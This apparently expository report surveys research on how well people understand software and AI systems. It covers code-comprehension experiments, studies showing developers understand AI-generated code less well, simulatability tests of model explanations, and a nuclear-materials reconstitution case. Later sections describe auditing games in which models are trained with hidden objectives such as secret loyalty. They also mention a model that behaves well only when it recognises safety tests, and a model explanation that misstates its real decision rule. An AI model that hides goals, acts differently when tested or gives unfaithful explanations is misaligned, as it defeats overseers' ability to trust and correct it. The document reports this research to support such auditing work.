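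Just over half of the experiments tested only students, and about one in ten tested only professionals. Thirty-seven studies found that experience affects comprehension, and 12 found no effect. Feitelson thinks dividing people into students and professionals is too crude, because some students have worked as programmers and long experience doesn't guarantee skill. He would prefer to test skill separately.

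**Prior knowledge.** A programmer who recognises a textbook sorting algorithm can say what it does without reading it closely. Someone who knows the billing firm's pricing rules has a similar advantage with `month_bill`. Familiar words can also mislead. Avidan and Feitelson took six real functions and replaced the variable names with single letters. For three of them, this did not significantly change how long people took, and all the mistakes came from people who saw the original names.

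People can sometimes guess the right answer without understanding the code. Feitelson describes a multiple-choice test of whether people remembered a variable name, in which only one of the four options made sense as a name. Yes-or-no questions are also easy to guess. Someone who answers ten of them by tossing a coin has a 17% chance of getting at least seven right.

**Speed and accuracy.** In a timed test, one engineer may answer after a quick look while a more cautious colleague checks everything twice. Some researchers account for this by combining speed and accuracy, for example by dividing the number of correct answers by the time taken. Suppose Ana answers nine out of ten questions correctly in 30 minutes and Ben answers six correctly in 15 minutes. Ben ranks higher, with 0.4 correct answers per minute to Ana's 0.3, despite getting four answers wrong. That ranking might be right for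 choosing someone to fix an outage quickly, but it is wrong for choosing who should approve changes to the ledger.

Time and errors may reflect different kinds of difficulty. When Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson showed people various loops, those that counted down took a little longer to understand, while those that started or stopped in an unusual place caused more errors. The researchers suggested that time reflects how hard the code is, and errors reflect how far it departs from what people expect. Averaging the two would hide this difference.

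### Why one task is not enough

Feitelson recommends giving people several tasks, because each reflects a different aspect of understanding. His list starts with finding a word in the code, moves on to predicting what the code prints, explaining its purpose and fixing faults, and ends with explaining why a whole system is structured as it is. Using several tasks also makes it harder to rely on shortcuts. For example, an engineer could adapt `month_bill` to Japanese yen, which has no cents, by changing the 2 in the last line to a 0, without learning which days it charges for. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) reports an experiment that combined mental simulation with maintenance exercises and gave more points for harder questions.

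Reporting the results of different tasks separately is better than adding them up. Arvan and colleagues warn that a total can hide real differences when it mixes good questions with poor ones, such as questions about syntax. Separate results also help identify what an engineer needs to work on. An engineer who predicts outputs correctly but can't find the double charge may need to learn the firm's pricing rules, while one who knows the rules but predicts 50 needs to read the code more carefully.

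Researchers disagree about whether repairing and changing code belong in a comprehension test. Wyrich and colleagues think these tasks are less suitable because they also require problem-solving, and would use them to study maintenance instead. Oertel and colleagues also have doubts about their fault-finding test, because participants remembered their own code better than generated code, so the test may have measured memory. Both concerns justify caution in an experiment that tries to isolate how people read code. They matter less to a firm that needs to know whether anyone can repair its billing service, because that repair will also require problem-solving.

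### What is still missing

The field has no agreed definition of code comprehension. In 2023, Wyrich defined it as the intentional act of inferring the meaning of source code and the degree to which a person succeeds. He distinguishes what the code does, what it should do and what its author intended, though intent is an awkward thing to ask about when the author was an agent. Three years later, he and his co-authors wrote in the facets paper that the field still had no shared definition. Two experiments can therefore both be described as measuring "comprehension" when they tested quite different things.

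There is no standard test. Each of the 95 experiments had its own design, so nobody can say whether seven correct answers out of ten is a good score for a professional engineer. Bartl and colleagues hope to build a shared collection of tested tasks, sorted by facet, and have published their own tasks as a start. Standard questions would make it easier to compare engineers' answers across teams and over time, but the firm would still need new questions about its own code.

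The largest gap is in tests of whole systems. Only three of the 95 experiments used private code from companies. Feitelson notes that understanding a system means knowing how its components interact and why its designers arranged them that way, and that people build up this knowledge over time. A one-hour test of short functions misses most of this knowledge. Some researchers have asked graduate students to add features to programs of around 100,000 lines, and others have proposed hiring professionals for days or months. The billing firm could run such a test by having engineers move the service to a new card company and checking whether they keep the ledger entry before the payment request.

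AI tools make it harder to tell where a correct answer came from. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) describes an eight-question test that asked programmers what they had needed to modify in an existing codebase, and where. The test couldn't show whether they had found the place themselves or learned it from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. The paper recommends testing people again after a delay and asking them to debug or extend the code.

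None of the 95 experiments examined how understanding code affects anything else, so they give the billing firm no direct evidence that engineers who score well will make fewer mistakes when they approve changes.

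## How well do people understand code that AI wrote for them?

Oertel and colleagues found that none of the same 95 experiments tested how well people understood code they had produced themselves. Researchers usually assumed that people who write code come to understand it. Now that people can ask AI for code, several teams have tested that assumption. Most found that people who used AI understood the resulting code less well than people who wrote more of it by hand. The gap ranges from nothing measurable to more than 35 percentage points on one kind of question.

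### Own code, generated code and a stranger's code

Oertel and colleagues gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice from customer type and order size. Each person wrote one solution by hand, produced another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third task. They did not know a comprehension test would follow. The experimenter then planted four faults in each of the person's two solutions, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code.

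| | Written by hand | Chat-assisted | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The estimates in the third row come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. People were about 22% faster in their own code than in chat-assisted code, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be trivial or large. The difference between chat-assisted and unseen code is much clearer: people were 52% faster in chat-assisted code, with an interval from about 40% to 62%. Some of that advantage may come from having worked on the problem at all, since no participant had tried to solve the task behind the unseen code.

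The chat assistant cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to less than 15, while the search for faults took only half a minute longer. But people missed one fault in five in the chat-assisted code, compared with about one in nine in their own, and a missed fault in an invoice can cost a firm more than the time saved is worth.

Memory accounts for part of the gap. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chat-assisted code. These memories probably fade, so handwritten code might lose some of its advantage after a few months.

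### What agent users know about their code

Users of a chat assistant have to put the code into the program themselves, so they have to look at it at least briefly. A coding agent removes that step. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web version of tic-tac-toe in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt nearly everything themselves. The experiment therefore compared using an agent with something close to writing the code by hand.

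Afterwards, an AI model wrote up to 12 questions about each student's own code. Students answered without access to their files, although some questions included a snippet.

| Question | Agent | Restricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

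When choosing between two snippets, agent users scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they barely recognised their own code. Poor memory can't explain the whole loss, because students could see the snippet when they explained its purpose.

The last row is surprising, since predicting the effect of a change is closer to a maintainer's work than recognising a snippet. In one such question, the page element that shows whose turn it is gets a new identifier while the rest of the program still looks for the old one, so the display would never update. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users do understand how their website behaves. The first explanation fits poorly with the scores, as both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong. But each student answered at most three of these questions, and a true gap of about 18 percentage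 points between the groups is within the statistical uncertainty.

Students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot, so the task tested how well people could extend the code without an agent but with some AI help. The two groups did about equally well. Agent users started with more complete code, which made the task easier, but they understood it less well, which made the task harder. A statistical model estimates these effects at plus 18 and minus 20 percentage points. The model assumes that understanding code helps people extend it, which is plausible, but the researchers could not test this by assigning understanding at random.

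Students who had done better on a test of web programming built better games than weaker students when using the chatbot, but games of similar quality when using the agent. With the agent, they still understood their code better. A manager at the billing firm could therefore no longer tell from finished features which engineers understood their code.

### Finishing more and explaining less

In *More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants (47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers) each did one programming task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI. They had up to 75 minutes for each task. The tasks included adding features to a Snake game and writing tests for a program that manages films. The median completeness score was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without.

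OpenAI's o1 then wrote questions about each person's code. Some were closed questions about which line did a certain job, and others were open questions about the program's logic or the reasons for a choice. Participants could look at their code but could not use AI or the web. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% for code written with AI and 100% for code written without it. Martin-Lopez and colleagues call the ability to answer such questions "code ownership", a term that more often means the share of a component's changes made by one person.

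Everyone in such an experiment produces a different program, so each program needs its own questions, and using AI to write them makes this practical. A company could do the same, but someone would have to check the questions. The researchers reviewed all 1,170 questions and discarded 120. Some could be answered with a keyword search, and others made no sense, such as asking why a participant had added a feature that the instructions required. Two of the researchers also rated the difficulty of 100 questions without knowing which were about AI-assisted code, and gave both sets almost the same average rating.

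The medians make the loss look larger than it was on average. The researchers estimate that AI use lowered the chance of a correct answer by 6 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 11. The test may have been too easy to show the full difference, since many people who worked without AI answered everything correctly. AI use cut the odds of a correct answer by 55% for open questions and 39% for closed ones. Only the result for open questions was statistically significant, but the intervals overlap so much that AI use may harm performance on both types equally.

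The largest loss of understanding came in the task where AI helped most. Twelve master's students had to write a set of tests from scratch, some with AI and some without. Median completeness was 100 with AI and 42.5 without, but students who used AI answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for those who didn't.

A percentage of correct answers also doesn't measure how much code the questions cover. Someone who finishes most of a task with AI and answers seven out of eight questions correctly may understand more working software in total than someone who finishes a third of it by hand and answers every question correctly. But the person who used AI doesn't understand part of their program, while the other person understands all of their smaller one.

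### How much people leave to the AI

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether AI hinders learning in a randomised trial, which the AI company Anthropic summarised in 2026. They had 52 mostly junior software engineers write two features with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. One group could use an AI assistant able to write the entire solution. Everyone knew they would take a quiz afterwards without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on debugging questions. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. The AI group finished the coding task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

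The quiz tested knowledge of the library, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that someone misunderstood the program they had just written. Scores depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve people relied on it to write or debug their code, and their average scores ranged from 24% to 39%, depending on how they did this. Another twelve asked it to explain its code or answer conceptual questions, and their averages ranged from 65% to 86%, though the group that averaged 86% had only two people. Seven of these twelve asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI.

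Other experiments had similar results. In Oertel and colleagues' study, people found faults more slowly if more of their final code came from the chat assistant, or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. Balepur and colleagues found that students who approved the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted edits just by sending the next prompt.

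People in these studies chose how to use the AI, so their habits may be a sign of ability rather than a cause of understanding. The students who approved each file had also scored higher on a web programming test beforehand. To find out whether careful review helps, researchers would have to randomly choose which agent users must do it.

Agents seem to make people read less code than chat assistants do. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens and brain activity of 11 students who used GitHub Copilot Chat in one session and the Cursor coding agent in another. They divided each session into cycles, each covering the checks a student made between one prompt and the next. On their own projects, students read code in 29% of cycles with the agent and 73% with the chat assistant. On an unfamiliar project, the figures were 34% and 62%. Students viewed the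 running app more often with the agent, in 83% of cycles compared with 47% with the chat assistant.

Schutz and colleagues did not measure comprehension, but their recordings suggest an explanation for Balepur and colleagues' results. People who mostly watch the app could learn how it behaves without learning what its code looks like or what each part is for. The EEG readings indicated a higher mental load with the agent, so people did not seem to put in less effort even though they read less.

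### Experiments that found no clear loss

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar sports website of about 3,800 lines, first without Copilot and then with it. Copilot halved the time they needed for the first part of the work and raised the average number of tests their code passed from 4.2 to 7.2 out of 13. Their scores on comprehension questions averaged 7.86 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.27 with it, a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

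Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the website better. All else being equal, that should have raised their scores, so the order of the tasks may have hidden some harm to understanding from Copilot. Students who scored in the top half for understanding while using Copilot switched from writing code to looking it over 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the other half.

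Oertel and colleagues summarise an experiment with 21 participants in which Alakmeh and colleagues also found no major difference in comprehension between people who used AI and people who didn't. But participants who let the AI direct their work did well only while they could use it, and struggled when they had to show that they understood the code or use what they had learned on other tasks.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment, tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for somebody else to work on. Of its 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI. Others then received one of these solutions at random and developed it further without AI. These new developers took about as long whether or not the original author had used AI, and the quality of their code did not differ significantly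 either.

### Do people notice the difference?

Participants' ratings of their own understanding were somewhat informative in these experiments, although people often overrate how well they understand things. Before the search for faults, Oertel and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding of their own code and their chat-assisted code from 1 to 5. Twelve people rated their own code higher, three rated the chat-assisted code higher, and 18 rated both the same. Each additional point was associated with about 20% less time per fault. However, 17 of the 33 people gave their chat-assisted code the top score, and participants missed a fifth of the faults in such code on average. Ten people admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done".

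In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did. Across both groups, these ratings were useful enough to inform a manager, but they accounted for only about a third of the variation in comprehension scores. Agent users recognised that they understood less and still preferred to keep using the agent, so knowing about the gap may not be enough to make people close it.

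### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 | Chat assistant or by hand | Find planted faults | 80% against 88.5% |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | Agent or restricted chatbot | Questions about own code | Lower on recall and purpose, similar on effects of changes |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | 69 | Any AI tools or none | Questions about own code, with the code visible | Median 87.5% against 100% |
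| Anthropic | 52 | AI assistant or none | Quiz on a new library | 50% against 67% |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | Copilot or none | Questions about an existing codebase | 7.27 against 7.86 out of 15, not significant |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 | AI or none | Comprehension of an existing codebase | No major difference |
| Borg and colleagues | 151 | Code from authors with or without AI | Develop a stranger's code further | No significant difference |
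| Schutz and colleagues | 11 | Agent or chat assistant | None, only observation | Read code in 29–34% of cycles against 62–73% |

Borg and colleagues tested strangers to the code rather than the people who wrote it, so their result is compatible with the losses that others found. Someone who wrote the code normally has an advantage over a stranger. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, chat users kept about 60% of that advantage when measured by faults found, and about 80% by time per fault. At the billing firm, an engineer who used a chat assistant might therefore pass on code that is no harder for a new colleague to work on than code written without one, but have less of an advantage over that colleague when something breaks.

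The results also depend on what people are asked. Scores dropped the most with AI when people had to recognise or explain code they had just produced. Qiao and colleagues asked mainly about the surrounding website, and people may learn little about 3,800 lines of existing code in half an hour of programming, with or without AI. Even without Copilot, their students earned only 52% of the points.

How much work the person still has to do probably explains much of the rest. The agent users in Balepur and colleagues' experiment scored 23 percentage points lower on the purpose of their code, while the share of faults that Oertel and colleagues' chat users found was 8.5 percentage points lower. These figures come from different tests, so they don't prove that agents do more harm than chat assistants. No experiment in the table gave the same test to people who wrote code by hand, people who used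 an ordinary chat assistant and people who used an agent.

### Professionals, large systems and newer models

Most participants in the experiments that tested people on their own code were students. Martin-Lopez and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the 22 professionals and researchers. The estimated loss was about the same as for all participants, but the interval was wide enough to include both a large loss and a clear gain. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) observed four professional software engineers using an agent to write a script for processing spreadsheets. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two could summarise the first one. The study had no comparison group, and a good engineer might reasonably ignore the number of functions.

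The programs were also small, and the tests came soon after the work. The website with about 3,800 lines was one of the largest, and Oertel and colleagues' tasks each required a single method. Some of their participants thought the gap would grow with the size of the task. Nobody in these experiments used an agent on the same system for months before taking a test. Over that time, an engineer might learn the system by reviewing changes and fixing failures, or might understand less of it with each change they accept unread.

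Most of the AI models were old or modest by the standards of late 2026. Borg and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Balepur and colleagues used a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and Oertel and colleagues ran a fairly small model on their own server with its reasoning mode turned off. Oertel and colleagues note that a better model could improve or reduce understanding. It might write code that is easier to follow because it is closer to what people expect, but it would also make fewer mistakes, giving people fewer reasons to look at the code. The results from the master's students who wrote tests with AI are weak evidence for the second possibility, since these students had the most complete work and understood it least.

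## Can people predict and explain what a trained AI model does?

Programmers who have lost track of code an agent wrote can still read it. A trained model consists of billions of numbers that can't be read that way, so researchers test how well people understand it by asking them to predict what it will do or explain why it did something.

Suppose the billing firm trains a model to decide refund requests. The model reads a customer's message and account history and answers "grant" or "refuse". The engineers know which past requests they trained it on and can look up any decision it has made. But they may still be unable to predict whether it would refuse a loyal customer who writes angrily.

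### Three levels of evaluation

Much of the research is about explanations that software produces, such as a display of which words in a message pushed the model towards refusing. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguished three levels at which to evaluate them:

- *Application-grounded evaluation* has real users do their real work. At the billing firm, support managers would look for wrongly refused refunds, some with the display and some without it.
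- *Human-grounded evaluation* has people, often without special training, do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, such as predicting the model's decisions.
- *Functionally-grounded evaluation* involves no people. Researchers calculate a property such as the length of an explanation and use it as a proxy for quality.

Doshi-Velez and Kim considered proxies most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question. Few researchers have run such experiments. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could identify only 128, or 0.7%, that had run tests with people. The true share is probably higher, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not for the common phrase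 "user study". An earlier review that they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that only one in five had tested users. Many of the 128 papers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, which measures the feeling of understanding that explanations easily produce.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Human-grounded evaluations usually use two prediction tasks. In *forward simulation*, a person predicts a model's output for a given input, much as participants in code-comprehension experiments predict what a function returns. In *counterfactual simulation*, a person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts how the output would change if the input were different.

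In a forward question about the refund model, a person would see a new request and predict whether the model will grant it. In a counterfactual question, they would see a request that the model refused and predict whether it would still refuse if the account were two years older. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally described a harder version, in which the person has to say what change would make the model grant the request. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people predict the effect of a given edit instead, because this is easier to do at scale.

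Their forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 inputs along with the correct answers and the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

Hase and Bansal attributed any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations, although seeing the examples a second time might also have helped a little. The counterfactual test also had two rounds. In the first, participants saw an input, the correct answer, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. In the second, they also saw an explanation of the original output.

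The forward test used separate inputs for explaining and testing because an explanation can reveal the answer. For example, the popular method LIME estimates how much each word or fact pushed a model towards its output. In this experiment, its explanations also included the output that LIME predicted, so anyone who saw the explanation for a test input could copy the answer. Three earlier studies used the same inputs for explaining and testing.

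### Scoring against a guess

Suppose the refund model refuses 90% of requests. Someone who answers "refuse" every time will score 90% without knowing anything else about it. An engineer who scores 92% has closed only a fifth of the gap between that guess and a perfect score:

(92 − 90) / (100 − 90) = 0.2

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to measure how much explanations help. Their baseline is the predictor's score without the explanation. They point out that the result becomes unstable when the baseline is high. On a test with 100 refund requests, the engineer's lead over the constant guess is only two answers, which could easily be luck.

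The result also depends on the mix of inputs. If the engineer reached 92% by correctly predicting 88 of the 90 refusals and four of the ten grants, the same skill would score about 69% on a test with equal numbers of refusals and grants. The constant guess would score 50% on that test, so the engineer would have closed 38% of the gap. A firm that repeats the test every month should therefore keep the mix the same.

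A cleverer guess is that the model will do the right thing. If the refund model follows the firm's policy 95% of the time, someone who knows the policy but has never seen the model can score 95%. Only cases where the model departs from the policy can test whether someone knows the model as well as the policy. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, and always giving the correct answer would score only 50%. They also chose the edits so that half changed the model's output. A score on such a test is a poor estimate of how often someone would be right in everyday work, where the model makes fewer mistakes, but it is much better evidence of whether they understand the model.

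### Do explanations help people predict?

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some students predicted the outputs of a model that judged whether film reviews were positive, and others predicted the outputs of a model that judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, they correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes.

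Most of the five kinds of explanation made no clear difference. LIME raised accuracy on the income model by 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 20. Explanations that compared an input with a typical example raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by almost 10 points. But the researchers made 20 such comparisons, so about one would look significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The researchers also found no evidence that students did better with explanations they rated more highly. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) summarises an earlier experiment in which visual explanations did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about pictures.

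Language models can now explain their own answers, but this may not help people much. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Each question was a variation on one that GPT-4 had already answered, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car instead of a car. People predicted 61.4% of the answers correctly without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and 63.4% with it. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some people abandoned a correct prediction after reading a plausible detail in the explanation that turned out not to matter.

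GPT-4 was an old model by 2026, and a study with 28 volunteers could miss a modest benefit. Still, an engineer who reads the refund model's explanations all day might become much more confident without getting much better at predicting its decisions.

### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

People who can predict what a model will do don't necessarily notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about each apartment or eight, but both versions made the same predictions for almost every apartment in the test.

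People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But the model greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see a formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In the last experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when people saw a message saying the apartment was unusual.

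People who saw a formula also seemed better at correcting the model in the third experiment, where everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model. The billing firm could follow the same order by having a manager decide a sample of refund requests before looking up the model's decisions.

Those participants were members of the public, but professionals can miss problems too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model, its data and one of two widely used explanation tools. The exercise contained six common problems. In one, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the model predict unusually high incomes at exactly that age. Four of the 11 noticed this problem. Another saw the spike on the chart and didn't know the reason for it, but concluded that it "makes sense".

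On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of doubt as a success. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts in which the researchers had swapped the most and least important facts. This group was less confident in the model but considered it about as ready for use as the others did.

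### AI models in place of people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have AI models make the predictions. Mayne and colleagues had five AI models predict how 18 others would answer 7,000 questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The predictors saw the model's answer to a similar question that differed in one or two facts. Also seeing the model's explanation of that answer closed 11% to 37% of the gap between their score without it and a perfect score, depending on the model.

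About 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. It sacrificed the men both times, which nobody could have predicted from the principle it gave.

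These results show that explanations contain useful information, but AI predictors are poor substitutes for people. In Hong and Roth's study, an AI predictor gave the same answer as people only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The benefit also depended on the predictor, since explanations helped a weaker AI model about twice as much as a stronger one.

AI predictors can also take a shortcut by solving the task themselves instead of predicting the model's answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that they often do this. Given only a description of the task, without explanations or examples of the model's behaviour, AI predictors scored above 70% on several datasets. The researchers had balanced the inputs so that always giving the correct answer would score 50%, so the predictors must have made many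 of the same mistakes as the model. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

Hiding the names of the categories can block this shortcut. "Surgeon" becomes "Class 0", for example, and the predictor has to learn what each label means. But an explanation can then score well just by revealing the hidden name. Poché and colleagues wrote a fake explanation that revealed the name and nothing about how the model makes decisions, and it scored higher than all the real explanations they compared it with. They recommend including a fake explanation like this as a baseline, and choosing more inputs that the model gets wrong. Both precautions would also improve tests with people.

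Better instructions may not solve the problem. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) warned their AI predictor that assuming the model answers correctly "will NOT work". But when Poché and colleagues explicitly told AI predictors to simulate the model, the predictors' scores generally fell.

AI predictors can still help screen out useless explanations before anyone tests them on people. For example, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports that plain template sentences helped an AI predictor more than a fluent rewrite did. But a high score from an AI predictor would not show whether the billing firm's engineers understand the refund model.

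### Searching for a planted objective

Auditing exercises, or auditing games, test whether people can explain a model's behaviour. One team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams try to find out what it is. The organisers know the right answer because they chose the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early exercise with human teams in which three of the four teams found the objective.

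Four teams are too few to establish how good people are at this. Such an exercise is also hard to repeat regularly, because people who have learned the answer can't take part again with the same model. AuditBench makes repetition easier by providing 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country. Asking a model directly doesn't reveal its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues built the collection to test an AI investigator, but a company could also use the models to test its staff.

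The scores would depend heavily on how the organisers planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. Planted behaviours may also be easier to explain than natural ones, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* when they studied unexpected natural behaviours.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B model described a function as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returned numbers from 2 to 11. An AI investigator tested whether the function's input names, "max" and "min", had caused the error. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

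Karvonen and colleagues turned many such experiments into a test in which an AI predictor had to judge whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. They gave the predictor three tools for reading the model's internal activity. These tools had been useful in earlier auditing games, but none of them helped the predictor do better than reading the conversation alone. A planted behaviour often stands out because it shows up inside the model as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. But a natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the conversation, and the tools rarely showed which part mattered.

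The predictors in this result were AIs, and people might use the tools differently. But the method could supply good questions for testing people. A full investigation cost about one or two dollars, so a company could write new questions about its latest model before every test and check the answers by experiment.

### Forecasting results before an experiment

People who build models also have to predict what a change in training will do. The closest evidence comes from a test of whether experts can tell which of two research ideas will work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compared 25 human experts with an AI system that could search for related papers. On ideas about language processing, the AI system chose the better one 64.4% of the time and beat the experts by a large margin, so the experts can't have done much better than chance (50%),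 if they did better at all.

More tests like this could use the 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results described in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), but these pairs test knowledge of AI research in general. To test whether its researchers understand their own system, a company could have them forecast a new model's refusal rate and test scores before training it. A sensible baseline would be to assume that the results will match the previous model's. If nobody could beat that baseline, the cause might be poor understanding or results that are inherently hard to predict, so the company would learn more from comparing researchers' accuracy with one another's and over time.

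### Can someone predict a model without understanding it?

A support clerk who has seen thousands of refund decisions may predict the model well without knowing how it works, just as a clerk can predict bills without seeing the code. One could therefore object that prediction tests don't measure understanding. Karvonen and colleagues add that predicting the effect of an edit isn't useful in itself, since anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens.

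Prediction is enough for a clerk who only has to tell customers what to expect. Counterfactual questions, especially those about unusual changes, are harder to answer from experience alone.

The objection is stronger when people can't check a model's behaviour directly. Suppose a model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them as tests. Someone who has learned to predict it from those tests would wrongly expect it to behave well everywhere. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their own test is only a proxy for such cases, but argue that it is still worth using because a tool that fails on questions with known answers is unlikely to do better on harder ones. The same reasoning applies to people, although passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it.

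People can also see a model's mechanism and still fail to predict its output. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the full eight-fact formula were worse at predicting the model than people who saw no formula. A company should therefore test prediction and explanation separately. To test explanation, it could use Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual task and ask an engineer to change a refused request so that the refund model grants it. This is harder to pass by guessing than a yes-or-no question, but it tests only whether the engineer knows which inputs matter. To test whether someone understands the model's internal workings, the company could ask them to predict what will happen when part of the network is switched off, then switch it off and compare the result with the prediction.

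## Could people rebuild or repair the system without AI help?

Someone who can correctly predict and explain a system may still be unable to rebuild it. A reconstitution drill tests whether people can rebuild, repair or rerun a system without AI help. It is the most demanding test of understanding, partly because it isn't limited to questions chosen by an examiner. An engineer who rewrites the billing service's ledger has to settle hundreds of details that no quiz would cover, and the bills will be wrong if an important one is missing.

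Some organisations have faced this test for real, when they tried to remake something they had stopped making years earlier.

### A material that came out too pure

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making it around 1990, and the government later dismantled the factory except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a submarine warhead. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that by then the agency had few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

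NNSA saw the risk and planned to open a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant, and look into a substitute. The factory opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped for a time after 2003 because the money went to other warheads. NNSA also dropped the substitute at first, confident that it could make Fogbank again because it had done so before, although its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against this assumption. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished W76 was finished in September 2008, a year late.

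GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on solving the production problems, $23 million on the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited. (The often repeated figure of $92 million counts the substitute twice.)

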